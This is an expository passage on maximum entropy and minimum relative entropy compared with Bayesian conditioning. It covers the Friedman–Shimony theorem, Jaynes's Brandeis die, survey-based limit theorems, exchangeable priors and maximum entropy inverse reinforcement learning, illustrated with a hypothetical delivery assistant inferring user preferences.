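The delivery assistant, for example, gives each of the four combinations of the two traits a probability of 1/4. A message then gives the traits probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7. Because the traits start out independent, minimum relative entropy multiplies these, so the assistant's credence that the user has both becomes 0.56. Suppose the only other message it might have received gives 0.2 and 0.3, which would make that credence 0.06. The two messages must be equally likely for the expected credence in each trait to equal its prior of 1/2. But the expected credence that the user has both traits is then 0.31, while the prior was 0.25.

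Longer lists of messages can avoid this result. For example, one report might put "price-minded" at 0.8 or 0.2, and an unrelated report might put "accepts late delivery" at 0.7 or 0.3, with all four combined messages equally likely. The credence that both traits hold is then 0.56, 0.24, 0.14 or 0.06, which average exactly 0.25. None of the four messages is Jeffrey-like, yet minimum relative entropy agrees with conditioning after each one, because the rule treats the two reports as unrelated and in this example they are.

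### Are the two statements the same?

Several defenders of Jaynes replied to the theorem. Tribus and Motroni (1972), in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, deny any inconsistency. In a system with seven energy states numbered 1 to 7, the statement "the expected value is 4" leads to the same distribution as "I have no reason to choose one value over another". They conclude that the two statements lead to the same entropy because both "say the same thing".

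Friedman replies that this assumes what is in dispute, since the two statements are equivalent only for someone who already accepts Jaynes's rule. One gives enough information to fix an expected value, and the other gives none. In any case, the objection was that the middle state's probability can go down but never up, not that two statements give the same distribution. A Bayesian who knows that a credence can only go down should conclude that it is already too high.

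Gage and Hestenes tried to show that the certainty required by the theorem is harmless. A uniform distribution implies an expected energy equal to the plain average of the levels, so they argued that the learner's background information fixes the expected energy with probability 1. Friedman answers that they have confused an estimate with certainty that the estimate is right. The assistant's expected length is 2 before it hears from the user, but it isn't certain that a better informed assistant would also expect 2. If it were certain, no evidence could justify a different figure.

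Friedman suspects that theorems about long runs led to their mistake. If the assistant gives each length probability 1/3 on every question and treats the questions as independent, it should be almost certain that the average length over many questions will be close to 2. But an assistant that does not know what the user wants should not treat the questions as independent, because a user who has asked for long answers a hundred times will probably want one the next time.

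A defender could say that the states of a physical system in equilibrium are independent of one another. Friedman replies with a dilemma. If the probabilities are degrees of belief, a uniform prior makes sense but independence does not. If they are physical tendencies of the system, independence makes sense, but it is unclear what a prior distribution over the states would be.

Gage and Hestenes also complained that Friedman and Shimony had misdescribed the constraint as evidence about an expected value, when Jaynes's method needs a statement that the expected value is a particular number. Friedman sees a further difficulty here, because a finite amount of evidence can at best place an expected value within an interval. Maximum entropy then gives the uniform distribution if the interval contains the plain average, and otherwise uses the end of the interval nearest that average as the expected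 value. An assistant told that the average is between 2.4 and 2.6 therefore updates as if told it is 2.4, and its credence in "medium" falls to 0.292. Intervals still never raise that credence, so the theorem survives. The assistant would have to be certain that every interval it might hear contains 2, and then it would never learn anything from them.

### The centre of the die

Hobson accepted the conclusion in 1972. He proved that if a learner's data do not link one trial to another, maximum entropy makes the learner certain that the long-run average will equal the expected value. A learner told only that a die is a cube with one to six spots on its sides would therefore be certain that its rolls will average 3.5 in the long run. Hobson found this reasonable. If the die turns out to be heavily weighted near one face, the prediction will be wrong, but he blamed the incomplete data rather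 than the inference.

Shimony's answer starts from the die's centre of mass, which lies somewhere inside the die. If it is nearer to one face, the opposite face comes up more often. To be certain that the rolls will average 3.5, one must therefore assign probability zero to every location that would produce a different average. Those locations make up most of the die's volume, and perhaps almost all of it. A method meant to respect ignorance shouldn't rule them out based on a description that includes nothing about weighting.

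Hobson could say that using one die throughout already links the rolls. Shimony replies that this would not help Jaynes, because the original theorem did not assume unlinked trials. That theorem did not cover the standard die, but it applies if the 6 is renumbered as a 9, since the average is then 4, which is one of the faces. Shimony's extended proof covers the standard die directly.

Suppose instead that the data contain no information about how the trials are related, not even whether they involve the same object. Hobson's result then follows if we apply maximum entropy to whole sequences of outcomes. But the trials could still be related, and Shimony finds the maximum entropy principle highly suspect if it makes us nearly certain that they aren't, just because we lack information.

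With that certainty, the assistant can't learn from a user's earlier requests what she will want next. There are 59,049 possible sequences of lengths for ten questions. If the assistant gives them all equal probability and the user then asks for long answers to the first nine, its credence that she wants a long answer to the tenth is still 1/3. Shimony notes that only one of the rules for inductive reasoning that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap studied makes trials independent in this way, and Carnap rejected it.

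The defence that removes the odd drift in one credence assumes that the user's past choices are irrelevant to the next one. For anyone who wants to use maximum entropy to learn preferences, this assumption is the most damaging part of the exchange, since the drift alone might not be a reason to reject the rule.

### Assigning priors and supposing

Maximum entropy might be a way to choose priors rather than to update them. *Prior Probabilities* (Jaynes, 1968) presents it as a step towards doing this in decision theory. Once a statistician has specified the loss function, the sample and how the data arise, the choice between admissible decisions depends only on the prior. On this view, an assistant that begins with a known average of 2.5 and one that begins with no information have different priors. Neither has changed from one distribution to the other, so there is no update to criticise.

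But the theorem does not depend on anyone moving from one distribution to the other. In *The status of the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (1993), Shimony reads a conditional probability as the reasonable degree of belief in a hypothesis if certain evidence is all the evidence there is. If both distributions are conditional probabilities in this sense, the laws of probability connect them, whichever evidence the learner has. To avoid the theorem, a defender of maximum entropy has to deny that "the average is 2.5" is a proposition that can have a probability at all. That position is consistent and fits the view that a constraint is a limit on credences. But it is little help to an assistant, because the assistant receives the average as a message and can form a credence about which number it will receive.

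Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, traces the dispute to the rule that turns data into a constraint. The usual rule sets the expected value equal to an observed average. Uffink finds Jaynes's argument for this rule unsatisfactory, considers alternatives, and argues that whether maximum entropy conflicts with conditioning depends crucially on which rule is chosen. Grünwald and Halpern point out that the conflict nearly disappears when the average is taken over many outcomes.

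Skyrms (1987), in *Updating, supposing, and maxent*, separates two uses of the rule. He judges that it fails as a general way to update credences, because it violates dynamic coherence, the demand that a person's credences at different times fit together. An assistant that updates this way can lose money on bets. Before any report, it would pay 0.333 for a ticket worth 1 if the user wants medium answers. After hearing "2.5", it would sell the same ticket for 0.268, losing 0.066 whatever the user wants. It would lose the same amount after hearing "1.5", and no reported average would let it sell at a profit.

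Skyrms thinks maximum entropy works much better for supposing, where someone moves from one set of chances to another for the sake of argument, than for updating. A developer might ask what share of the system's answers would have to be long if users wanted an average length of 2.5. The assistant can answer 61.6% and then go back to its old credences. No message has arrived, so the supposed credences don't have to average back to the prior. According to Skyrms, the same features that suit maximum entropy to supposing make it unsuitable for updating.

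### When an old constraint still applies

In the disputes so far, the constraint came last. Seidenfeld also considers what happens when an event follows it. Someone accepts that the expected roll of a die is 3.5, and maximum entropy gives each face 1/6. She then learns that the roll was odd. She can condition, or she can apply maximum entropy again to both pieces of information:

| Method | 1 | 3 | 5 | Expected roll |
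|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on "odd" | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 3 |
| Maximum entropy, keeping the average of 3.5 | 0.216 | 0.318 | 0.466 | 3.5 |

This also counts against Tribus and Motroni. Someone who knows nothing about the die starts from the same six probabilities, but on learning "odd" she assigns 1/3 to each odd face under either method. The two statements have different consequences even for someone who follows Jaynes's rule throughout, so they aren't equivalent.

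Seidenfeld's Result 1 is that the methods always agree when the prior is uniform and every constraint gives some event a probability of 0 or 1. "She does not want a short answer" is one such constraint. More generally, if earlier constraints state averages, the methods agree whenever conditioning on a newly learned event leaves those averages unchanged. For instance, if the learner finds out that the roll was either a 1 or a 6, both methods give each number a probability of 1/2, and the expected roll stays at 3.5.

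Jon Williamson argues in *Objective Bayesianism, Bayesian Conditionalisation and Voluntarism* (2011) that the disagreement between maximum entropy and conditioning counts against conditioning, not against maximum entropy as critics claim. In his view, a person's credences should satisfy all the constraints her evidence imposes, and she should work them out from scratch when the evidence changes. Conditioning on "odd" gives an expected roll of 3, so if her evidence still requires 3.5, conditioning makes her violate that requirement.

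The argument's conclusion follows if its condition holds, but the condition is often false. Suppose a user's average preferred length over all her questions is 2.5, and the assistant assigns probabilities of 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616 to her wanting a short, medium or long answer to the next question. She then says she doesn't want a medium answer to this one. Conditioning gives 0.159 for short and 0.841 for long, with an expected length of 2.68. That is reasonable, because an average over all her questions doesn't require the expected length for one question to stay at 2.5 after she has said something about it. If the figure of 2.5 instead came from a colleague who had already heard her remark and was describing this question, the assistant should keep it and assign 0.25 to short and 0.75 to long, as Williamson's rule does.

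### The order of updates

Giffin and Caticha (2007), in *Updating Probabilities with Data and Moments*, turn this distinction into a procedure. They minimise relative entropy over pairs of a hypothesis θ and a possible observation x. Observing x′ is then a constraint that gives x′ probability 1, and the update reproduces Bayes's rule. If there is also a constraint on the expected value of some quantity f(θ), the result is

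q(θ) = P(θ | x′) exp(βf(θ))/Z

This is the Bayesian posterior multiplied by an exponential factor, with β chosen so that the final credences satisfy the constraint.

The answer depends on whether the learner applies the constraints together or one after another. Giffin and Caticha's example is a factory that makes loaded dice with poor quality control, so each die is loaded differently. On average over the factory's output, a 2 is twice as likely as a 5. A customer buys one die and tosses it many times. She should use the factory's average to form a prior and then condition on her tosses. Her credences then no longer have to satisfy the average, because it describes the factory's output and matters less for her die the more she tosses. A quality engineer studying the whole output tosses dice picked at random. The average remains true of that output, so he should apply it and his data together.

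The same choice can change an assistant's conclusions a great deal. Suppose it hears an average of 2.5, and the user also presses the "tell me more" button, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 if she wants short, medium and long answers:

| Order | Short | Medium | Long | Expected length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average, then the press | 0.020 | 0.137 | 0.843 | 2.82 |
| The press, then the average | 0.112 | 0.277 | 0.612 | 2.5 |
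| Both together | 0.112 | 0.277 | 0.612 | 2.5 |

If 2.5 is the average for users in general, this user is like the customer's die, and the first row is right. In the other rows, the press hardly changes the assistant's credences, because the constraint pulls their average back to 2.5. An assistant that applied every constraint to its final credences would discard most of what it had observed about the individual user.

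Some critics regard any dependence on order as a defect, since conditioning on two events gives the same result in either order. Giffin and Caticha call it a feature, because the same constraints can convey different information in a different order. A Bayesian can partly agree. In a sophisticated space, "2.5" from a developer who has seen the button press is a different event from "2.5" from one who hasn't. But that difference comes from what the developer knew, not from the order itself. If the assistant just opens two old messages in a different order, its conclusions should not change, and a procedure that goes by order alone would change them. So the assistant needs to know what each constraint is about and whether it still holds.

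Caticha (2021), in *Entropy, Information, and the Updating of Probabilities*, argues that relative entropy is the only general tool for updating and that Bayes's rule is a special case. The Friedman–Shimony theorem does not contradict the claim about Bayes's rule, because the theorem concerns stated averages, not events. Anyone who accepts both Caticha's view and the theorem must give up the requirement that expected posteriors equal the prior, at least for constraints.

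Giffin and Caticha are willing to do without a larger space. They grant that a Bayesian can always treat an expected value as the average of a large number of imaginary trials and condition on that average. But they object that nobody ran the trials, and they think using the expected value as given is safer than adding assumptions about an invented experiment.

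## A reported average from many people

Giffin and Caticha's objection to invented trials does not apply when an average comes from a survey, because real people gave the answers. Surveys also provide the best case for minimum relative entropy. If the people surveyed are independent draws from a known population, conditioning on their average gives almost the same credences about any one of them as minimizing relative entropy does.

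### The Brandeis die

The standard example comes from lectures Jaynes gave at Brandeis University in 1962. Someone has thrown a die many times and reports only that the average was 4.5, rather than the 3.5 expected from a fair die. Jaynes asked what probability each face should have on the next throw. Van Enk notes in *The Brandeis Dice Problem and Statistical Mechanics* (2014) that Jaynes invented the problem as a simple illustration of maximum entropy.

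Maximum entropy makes each face 1.449 times as probable as the one below it, so λ is 0.371:

| Face or rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

Suppose a developer asks 1,000 people whether couriers should leave parcels with a neighbour, on a scale from 1 (never) to 6 (always). She tells the delivery assistant only that the average rating was 4.5. If the assistant started with a probability of 1/6 for each rating, updating by minimum relative entropy gives the same probabilities as in the table. It would guess that about 347 of the 1,000 people answered 6 and about 54 answered 1.

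### Conditioning on the panel's average

Van Campenhout and Cover (1981) prove in *Maximum Entropy and Conditional Probability* that conditioning supports this guess if the ratings are independent draws from the assistant's prior. As the panel grows, the probability that a given member answered j, conditional on the panel's average, approaches the probability that the minimum relative entropy distribution gives to j. Physicists had used similar reasoning since 1922 to work out how a fixed total energy is shared among many particles.

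With a small panel the answer can be quite different. If two people average 4.5, their ratings add up to 9, so they must have given 3 and 6 or 4 and 5. Neither can have answered 1 or 2, though maximum entropy gives those ratings a combined probability of 0.133. The gap closes quickly as the panel grows:

| People on the panel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
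| 4 | 0.038 | 0.075 | 0.125 | 0.188 | 0.263 | 0.313 |
| 10 | 0.047 | 0.077 | 0.119 | 0.176 | 0.247 | 0.334 |
| Limit | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

For a panel of N people with average c, each row comes from

P(member answered j | average c) = p(j) × P(the others' ratings total Nc − j) / P(all the ratings total Nc)

To find the limit, Van Campenhout and Cover replace the prior p with a tilted population, p*(j) = p(j) exp(λj)/Z, and choose λ so that the population's average is c. The tilt multiplies the probability of any particular list of N ratings by exp(λ × total)/Z^N. All lists with the same total get the same factor, so it cancels once the assistant knows the total. The assistant can therefore reason as if the panel came from the tilted population.

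In that population, the expected panel average is 4.5. If the panel is large, the other members' answers are about equally likely to make up the rest of the total whether this member answered 1 or 6. Knowing the total therefore reveals almost nothing more about this member, and the probabilities of their possible answers stay close to p*, which is given by the exponential formula for minimum relative entropy.

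The theorem has exceptions, such as quantities so prone to extreme values that they have no mean, but none of these arise on a six-point scale. In the version for intervals, if the developer reports only that the average was between 4.4 and 4.6, the limit is the same as for an average of 4.4, because averages further from 3.5 are much less probable. Imre Csiszár extended the theorem to other kinds of constraint in 1984.

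Later work strengthens the result. *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* (2022) shows that, for suitable convex sets of permitted distributions, the relative entropy between the conditional distribution and its limit shrinks to zero. *Gibbs conditioning extended, Boltzmann conditioning introduced* describes a version in which any fixed number of members behave almost like independent draws from the limiting distribution. *A General Conditional Large Deviation Principle* (2021) replaces the assumption of independent draws with a more general condition on how fast unusual averages become improbable.

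### Counting the ways to reach an average

The same result follows from counting. If N_i people give rating i, the number of ways to assign those ratings to the panel is

N! / (N_1! × N_2! × … × N_6!)

For a large panel, the number of ways a set of shares can arise is roughly exp(N × H(f)), where N is the number of people, f lists the share who gave each rating, and H(f) is the entropy of those shares. A small difference in entropy therefore makes an enormous difference to the number of ways. For example, equal numbers of 3s, 4s, 5s and 6s also average 4.5, but with 1,000 people the maximum entropy shares can arise in about 10^96 times as many ways.

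Jaynes turned this into a concentration theorem, an argument he was already developing in *Where Do We Stand on Maximum Entropy?* (1978). The theorem covers all lists of N ratings that have the reported average, and ΔH is how far the entropy of a list's shares falls below the maximum. For large N, 2NΔH follows a chi-squared distribution. Its degrees of freedom equal the number of possible ratings minus the number of reported averages minus one, which is four here. The maximum entropy for an average of 4.5 is 1.614. Among lists of 1,000 ratings with that average, 95% have an entropy above 1.609, and only about one in 10,000 has an entropy below 1.602.

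A proportion of lists is a probability only if all the lists are equally likely. For the assistant, that means being sure in advance that people's ratings are independent and that each rating is equally common in the population. It would then have been almost certain that the average would be close to 3.5, and would have given an average of 4.5 or more a probability of about 1 in 10^79. The limit theorem is therefore consistent with the Friedman–Shimony theorem, under which conditioning can match maximum entropy only if the learner was certain that the average would be 3.5.

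An assistant that receives a reported average of 4.5 from 1,000 people should conclude that its assumption about the population was wrong, rather than that such an improbable average occurred by chance.

### The next person

Jaynes asked about the next throw, but the limit theorem concerns throws that contributed to the average. Porta Mana (2017), in *Maximum-entropy from the probability calculus*, complains that writers on maximum entropy rarely make clear which kind of throw they mean. The difference matters for an assistant because the user it serves is probably not on the panel.

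If the assistant is certain that all six ratings are equally common in the population, the panel's ratings are independent of a new user's rating, so each of her possible ratings still has a probability of 1/6.

To learn from the panel, an assistant that is unsure about the population needs a prior over the possible populations, which are the ways to divide people among the six ratings. The panel's average then makes some populations more credible than others. The assistant's credence in each rating is the share of people who give that rating, averaged over the populations and weighted by how credible each one is. Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone who could survey an unlimited number of people, and who thinks the order of their answers is irrelevant, must reason as if from such a prior. Statisticians call these models exchangeable.

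Porta Mana (2009), in *On the relation between plausibility logic and the maximum-entropy principle*, calculated the results for several priors and panel sizes, using dice. With an average of 5, his figures include:

| Whose rating, and what the assistant assumes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 0.021 | 0.039 | 0.072 | 0.136 | 0.255 | 0.478 |
| Member of a panel of 12, ratings equally common | 0.016 | 0.036 | 0.074 | 0.144 | 0.266 | 0.464 |
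| Next person, ratings equally common | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Next person after a panel of 12, flat prior over populations | 0.073 | 0.084 | 0.099 | 0.134 | 0.233 | 0.377 |
| Next person after a very large panel, flat prior | 0.040 | 0.050 | 0.067 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.543 |
| Next person after a very large panel, concentrated Dirichlet prior | 0.044 | 0.053 | 0.069 | 0.098 | 0.167 | 0.570 |

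With 12 people, maximum entropy is already close for a member of the panel but much too confident for the next person, and a larger panel does not necessarily fix that overconfidence. A very large panel shows that the population's average is 5, but many populations have that average, and the prior determines how much weight each gets. In the Brandeis case, a flat prior and a very large panel give 0.062, 0.078, 0.103, 0.153, 0.261 and 0.342, close to Jaynes's numbers but not the same. Frieden (1985), in *Dice, entropy, and likelihood*, also worked out Bayesian answers to Jaynes's problem and found that they differ radically from maximum entropy.

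The last row of the table comes from a Dirichlet prior that strongly favours populations with roughly equal shares, though the panel is large enough to outweigh it. The credences in that row minimise reversed relative entropy, which kept Judy Benjamin's credence in Blue at 1/2. So surveys can support either direction of relative entropy, depending on the prior over populations.

### A prior that leads to maximum entropy

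Porta Mana also finds a family of priors that lead to the maximum-entropy prediction for the next person. Each gives a population q a prior density roughly proportional to exp(L × H(q)), so a larger L favours evenly spread populations more strongly. If the panel is much larger than L, the data first narrow the possibilities to populations with the reported average, and the prior then selects the one with the greatest entropy, provided L is large. If L is much larger than the panel, the assistant practically ignores the survey. With L = 50 and a reported average of 5, the next person's probability of answering 6 is 0.224 after a panel of 12 and 0.480 after a very large one, compared with 0.478 under maximum entropy.

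The panel must also be much larger than the number of possible answers. This is easy with a six-point scale, but a survey about 100 yes-or-no traits has 2^100 possible answers, and no panel could be large enough.

Porta Mana chose L = 50 or slightly more for dice because it is hard to make a die that strongly favours one face. He could not find an intuitive assumption that leads to this family of priors. He concluded that maximum entropy is not a principle.

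The case for such a prior is weaker for people's preferences, which can easily be lopsided or polarised. Suppose the assistant knows from other surveys that nearly everyone either loves or hates having parcels left with neighbours. An average of 4.5 then suggests that about 70% of people answered 6 and 30% answered 1. Maximum entropy from a uniform prior would instead put 60% of people at 2, 3, 4 or 5.

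The assistant could also reach the maximum entropy answer for the next person by assuming that a panel's average is all it can ever learn from the panel about other people. This restricts the populations it considers to those of the exponential form, and the answer then follows if the panel is large. But if the developer later adds that half the panel answered 6, the assistant would have to ignore this when predicting a new user's rating. Porta Mana therefore prefers the prior over all populations, which lets the assistant use the extra fact.

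### Seidenfeld's Result 3

Seidenfeld's *Entropy and Uncertainty* answers no to Jaynes's question. Its Result 3 states that no exchangeable model gives the maximum entropy probabilities for the next throw when the constraint is the observed average.

Suppose the assistant initially gives each of the next person's six possible ratings a probability of 1/6, and would move to the maximum entropy distribution after learning any average from a panel of 1,000. By the Friedman–Shimony theorem, if it is conditioning, it must already be certain that the panel will average 3.5. Because it treats people as exchangeable, it must be equally certain that the average would be 3.5 with any one member replaced by person 1,001. Both averages can be 3.5 only if those two people gave the same rating. This holds for every member, so everyone must have given a rating of 3.5. That rating is not on the scale, so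 the assistant cannot be conditioning.

Result 3 rules out exact agreement, but the limit theorem and Porta Mana's priors give approximate agreement. The approximation improves only as the learner becomes more certain in advance that the average will be close to 3.5. With L = 50, the assistant starts out roughly 95% sure that the population's average is within half a point of 3.5, so its prior makes a report of 4.5 very unlikely. Grünwald and Halpern mention that Philip Dawid obtained related results in 2001.

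### An imaginary panel

In *Bayesian revision of a prior given prior-data conflict*, Bickel (2015) uses the limit theorem to justify minimum relative entropy even when nobody has run a survey. He considers someone who learns that a prior needs replacing, perhaps because trusted experts disagree with it. The person knows a set of acceptable priors but has no reason to choose any particular one.

For example, a developer might tell the assistant that its prior of 1/3 on each answer length is wrong and that the expected length should be at least 2.5. Bickel's method takes a long hypothetical list of independent draws from the old prior and conditions on the proportions in the list meeting the new requirement. As the list grows without limit, the result approaches the minimum relative entropy answer for an average of 2.5. Because the list is hypothetical, the method does not need a large sample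 of real data.

Bickel shows that the method does not change a prior that is already acceptable. It also gives the same result whether the learner revises the prior before or after using its data. He calls the update coherent because the learner conditions on an event in a larger space that agrees with the original prior before the correction.

The difficulty is that the draws are imaginary. The developer said that the old prior was wrong, but the method treats her remark as a report that a long series of draws from that prior had a very unlikely outcome. An assistant could instead consider why the prior was wrong and which other priors might be right, but it would then need a prior over populations again. Bickel's method avoids needing one by assuming that the old prior is the correct source of the imaginary draws.

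### Consistency axioms

In *Axiomatic Derivation of the Principle of Maximum Entropy and the Principle of Minimum Cross-Entropy* (1980), John Shore and Rodney Johnson defended minimum relative entropy without relying on a panel. They required an updating rule to give a unique answer that does not depend on the coordinates used to describe the problem. The rule should also give the same result whether the learner handles separate information about separate groups of possibilities one group at a time or all together. Their remaining axiom, system independence, requires something similar for separate information about independent systems. They argued that only minimum relative entropy meets all these requirements.

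Jos Uffink's *Can the Maximum Entropy Principle Be Explained as a Consistency Requirement?* (1995) argues that the uniqueness proofs are flawed or rest on unreasonably strong assumptions. The main problem is system independence. This assumption is reasonable if the learner knows that two systems are independent, but Shore and Johnson also apply it when the learner has no information about how the systems are related.

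Suppose the delivery assistant is told that the user is price-minded with probability 0.8 and accepts late delivery with probability 0.7. If it knows that these traits are independent, it must assign probability 0.56 to the user having both. If it doesn't know this, any probability from 0.5 to 0.7 is consistent with the report. In that case, the strong axiom still requires 0.56, but reversed relative entropy gives 0.586 and the chi-squared divergence gives 0.5.

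Uffink keeps the reasonable part of the axiom and finds that it allows a family of rules based on generalisations of Shannon entropy called Rényi entropies. When there is a prior, the corresponding measures of distance are the Rényi divergences. Relative entropy is one of these, reversed relative entropy is a limiting case, and the chi-squared divergence and the Hellinger distance rank distributions in the same order as two other members of the family. These are the four measures that gave Judy Benjamin credences in Blue between 0.5 and 0.556. The weakened axioms therefore don't determine which of the four to use.

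### Guarding against the worst population

The last main defence, which concerns prediction, comes from Peter Grünwald and Philip Dawid's *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory* (2004). Suppose the assistant's only information is that the population's average rating is 4.5. It must announce probabilities for the next person's rating, and its penalty is −log of the probability it gave to the rating that person chooses. Its goal is to minimise the highest expected penalty it could face across all populations with that average.

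Maximum entropy achieves this because its log-probabilities lie on a straight line. With q*(j) = exp(λj)/Z, the penalty for rating j is log Z − λj. The expected penalty therefore depends on the population only through its average:

expected penalty = log Z − 4.5λ = 1.614

Announcing q* has an expected penalty of 1.614, which equals the entropy of q*. Any other announcement q does worse if the population is q*, which is permitted, because its expected penalty there is 1.614 + D(q*‖q). The credences from the flat prior and a very large panel have an expected penalty between 1.52 and 1.67, depending on which permitted population is the true one.

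When the prior isn't uniform, minimum relative entropy offers a similar guarantee about improvement over the prior. Moving from the prior p to the new credences q* reduces the expected penalty by exactly D(q*‖p) in every population that satisfies the constraint. In the survey, where the prior is uniform, the expected penalty falls by 0.178, from 1.792 to 1.614.

Unlike the limit theorem, this argument applies directly to the next person, and it does not need a prior over populations. But it assumes that the population's average is 4.5. This is nearly true if the survey covered 1,000 people who are typical of the assistant's users, but it may be far off if the survey covered only two. If two people average 4.5 but all six ratings are equally common in the population, the maximum entropy credences have an expected penalty of 1.985, which is higher than the penalty for ignoring the survey.

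The answer also depends on the penalty. With squared errors, the best worst-case probabilities are 0.024, 0.081, 0.138, 0.195, 0.252 and 0.310, which also minimise the chi-squared divergence from a uniform prior. Bickel points out that arguments from broad classes of loss functions do not single out relative entropy. The logarithmic penalty suits an assistant that must report probabilities and should avoid calling anything nearly impossible without good reason. An assistant that only has to decide whether to leave a parcel with a neighbour faces different losses, perhaps small for a second delivery attempt and large for angering a customer who would have answered 1.

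## Inferring what people want from demonstrations

The developer who ran the parcel survey passed on only an average, but an assistant that watches someone act has the whole record of what they did. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward function behind a person's actions from such a record. One of its most popular methods first reduces the record to averages.

### Matching the averages

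Suppose an assistant is learning to plan a commuter's drive to work. Over 100 mornings, the commuter took the scenic road 70 times and the main road 30 times. If she always takes the better road, the two roads must be equally good, and any other split would be just as consistent with that.

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues treat the problem as one of meeting constraints. They describe each route by its features, such as miles of motorway or the number of left turns, and require a model of the driver's behaviour to have the same average features as the record. Many models usually do, so they choose the one with the greatest entropy, which favours no route more than the averages require. The result is the exponential formula again, with one multiplier for each feature:

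P(route) = exp(θ·f)/Z(θ)

Here f lists the route's features and θ lists the multipliers. Ziebart and colleagues interpret the multipliers as reward weights, so θ·f is the route's reward and the formula is the Boltzmann model with β = 1.

For the commuter, let f be 1 for the scenic road and 0 for the main road. The model must satisfy exp(θ)/(exp(θ) + 1) = 0.7, so the weight θ on the scenic road is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

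With two routes and one feature, the average already determines the behaviour, so maximising entropy adds nothing. Suppose she also stopped for coffee on 40 of the mornings. The number of scenic drives with coffee could then be anywhere from 10 to 40. The maximum entropy solution makes the two choices independent, which gives 28 such drives, with weights of 0.85 on the scenic road and −0.41 on coffee.

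Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proved in 2004 that if a person's true reward is a weighted sum of the listed features, a system that matches her average features earns the same average reward as she does, whatever the weights are. The system therefore also loses whatever reward she lost through her mistakes. If she would be happiest taking the scenic road every day but took it on only 70% of days, a system that matches that 70% does no better than she did.

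### The same weights from maximum likelihood

The assistant could also skip the constraint and fit the Boltzmann model to the record by maximum likelihood. The log-likelihood of the 100 mornings and its slope are

log L(θ) = 70θ − 100 log(1 + exp(θ))

slope = 70 − 100 exp(θ)/(1 + exp(θ))

The slope is the number of scenic drives in the record minus the number the model predicts. At θ = 0 it is 20, so the assistant should raise the weight. The slope reaches zero when the two numbers match, which again happens at θ = 0.85. With more features, the slope for each weight is the same difference, calculated for that weight's feature.

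*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) proves the equivalence for sequences of decisions when the reward is a weighted sum of features. If a neural network computes the reward instead, the assistant can still maximise the likelihood, but the argument from matching averages no longer applies.

The equivalence means that an assistant using maximum entropy still makes assumptions about how people choose. Economists reached the same formula from a different assumption, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The economists assumed that a person always takes the best option, but has some reasons that the observer cannot see.

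The weight is 0.85 under both interpretations, but they call for different kinds of help. If the 30 drives on the main road were slips, an assistant that plans her route should choose the scenic road every day. If she had early meetings on those mornings, it should check her calendar before choosing.

Maximum entropy also assumes that a person with no preferences would choose evenly. Zeng and colleagues describe a more general model that starts from a default pattern of behaviour and multiplies each option's default probability by an exponential of its reward. Suppose the commuter's satnav suggests the scenic road 90% of the time, and she would follow it if she didn't care. Taking the scenic road only 70% of the time then implies a weight of 0.85 − ln 9, or −1.35, so she prefers the main road. (Listing the scenic road twice would also change the default.)

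### Information the person did not have yet

Some outcomes depend on chance as well as choice. Suppose the main road is clear half the time and jammed half the time, and the commuter finds out only after she has taken it. There are then three possible journeys: the scenic road, a clear main road or a jammed main road. The entropy of whole journeys is greatest when all three are equally likely. Under this model, she would take the main road two-thirds of the time even if she had no preference between the roads, just because the main road's traffic is unpredictable.

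Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, correct this by counting only the uncertainty in the person's actions, given what she knew when she took each one:

causal entropy = E[−Σ log π(a_t | s_t)]

Here π(a_t | s_t) is the probability that she takes action a_t in situation s_t. Unpredictable traffic adds nothing to this sum, so a commuter with no preferences takes each road half the time.

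The difference also affects what the assistant infers about her preferences. Suppose the scenic road has a reward of 0, and the main road has a reward of 1 when clear and −3 when jammed, with each equally likely. The 2008 paper approximates the effect of chance by multiplying exp(reward) for each journey by the probability of its chance events. This gives the three journeys weights of 1, 1.359 and 0.025, so the model predicts that she takes the main road 58% of the time. It also predicts that the road is clear on 98% of those drives, as if she could choose the traffic. Maximum causal entropy averages over the traffic first, which gives the main road an expected reward of −1, and predicts that she takes it 27% of the time.

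Suppose she really takes it 27% of the time, and the assistant knows every reward except the one for a clear main road. Using the 2008 approximation, the assistant would infer that this reward is −0.38 instead of 1, and wrongly conclude that she prefers the scenic road even when the main road is clear. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey also show that maximum causal entropy keeps the worst-case guarantee for the logarithmic penalty when events unfold step by step.

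### One estimate or a posterior

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), which uses causal entropy, describes the method as choosing "the least biased explanation of the data". That description applies to the model of behaviour, because the method maximises the entropy of what the person does, not the entropy of the assistant's credences about her reward. It returns a single set of weights.

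In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed keeping a probability distribution over reward functions instead, as the delivery assistant did, and conditioning on the person's actions. Suppose the assistant's prior is uniform over the commuter's long-run chance of taking the scenic road:

| Record | Maximum entropy weight | Range with 95% of the posterior | Credence that she prefers the main road |
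|---|---|---|---|
| Scenic on 7 of 10 mornings | 0.85 | −0.45 to 2.10 | 0.113 |
| Scenic on 700 of 1,000 mornings | 0.85 | 0.71 to 0.98 | Practically 0 |

The constraint in both rows is "the average is 0.7", so maximum entropy cannot distinguish them. If she had taken the scenic road on all ten mornings, no finite weight would fit best, because the fit would keep improving as the weight grew.

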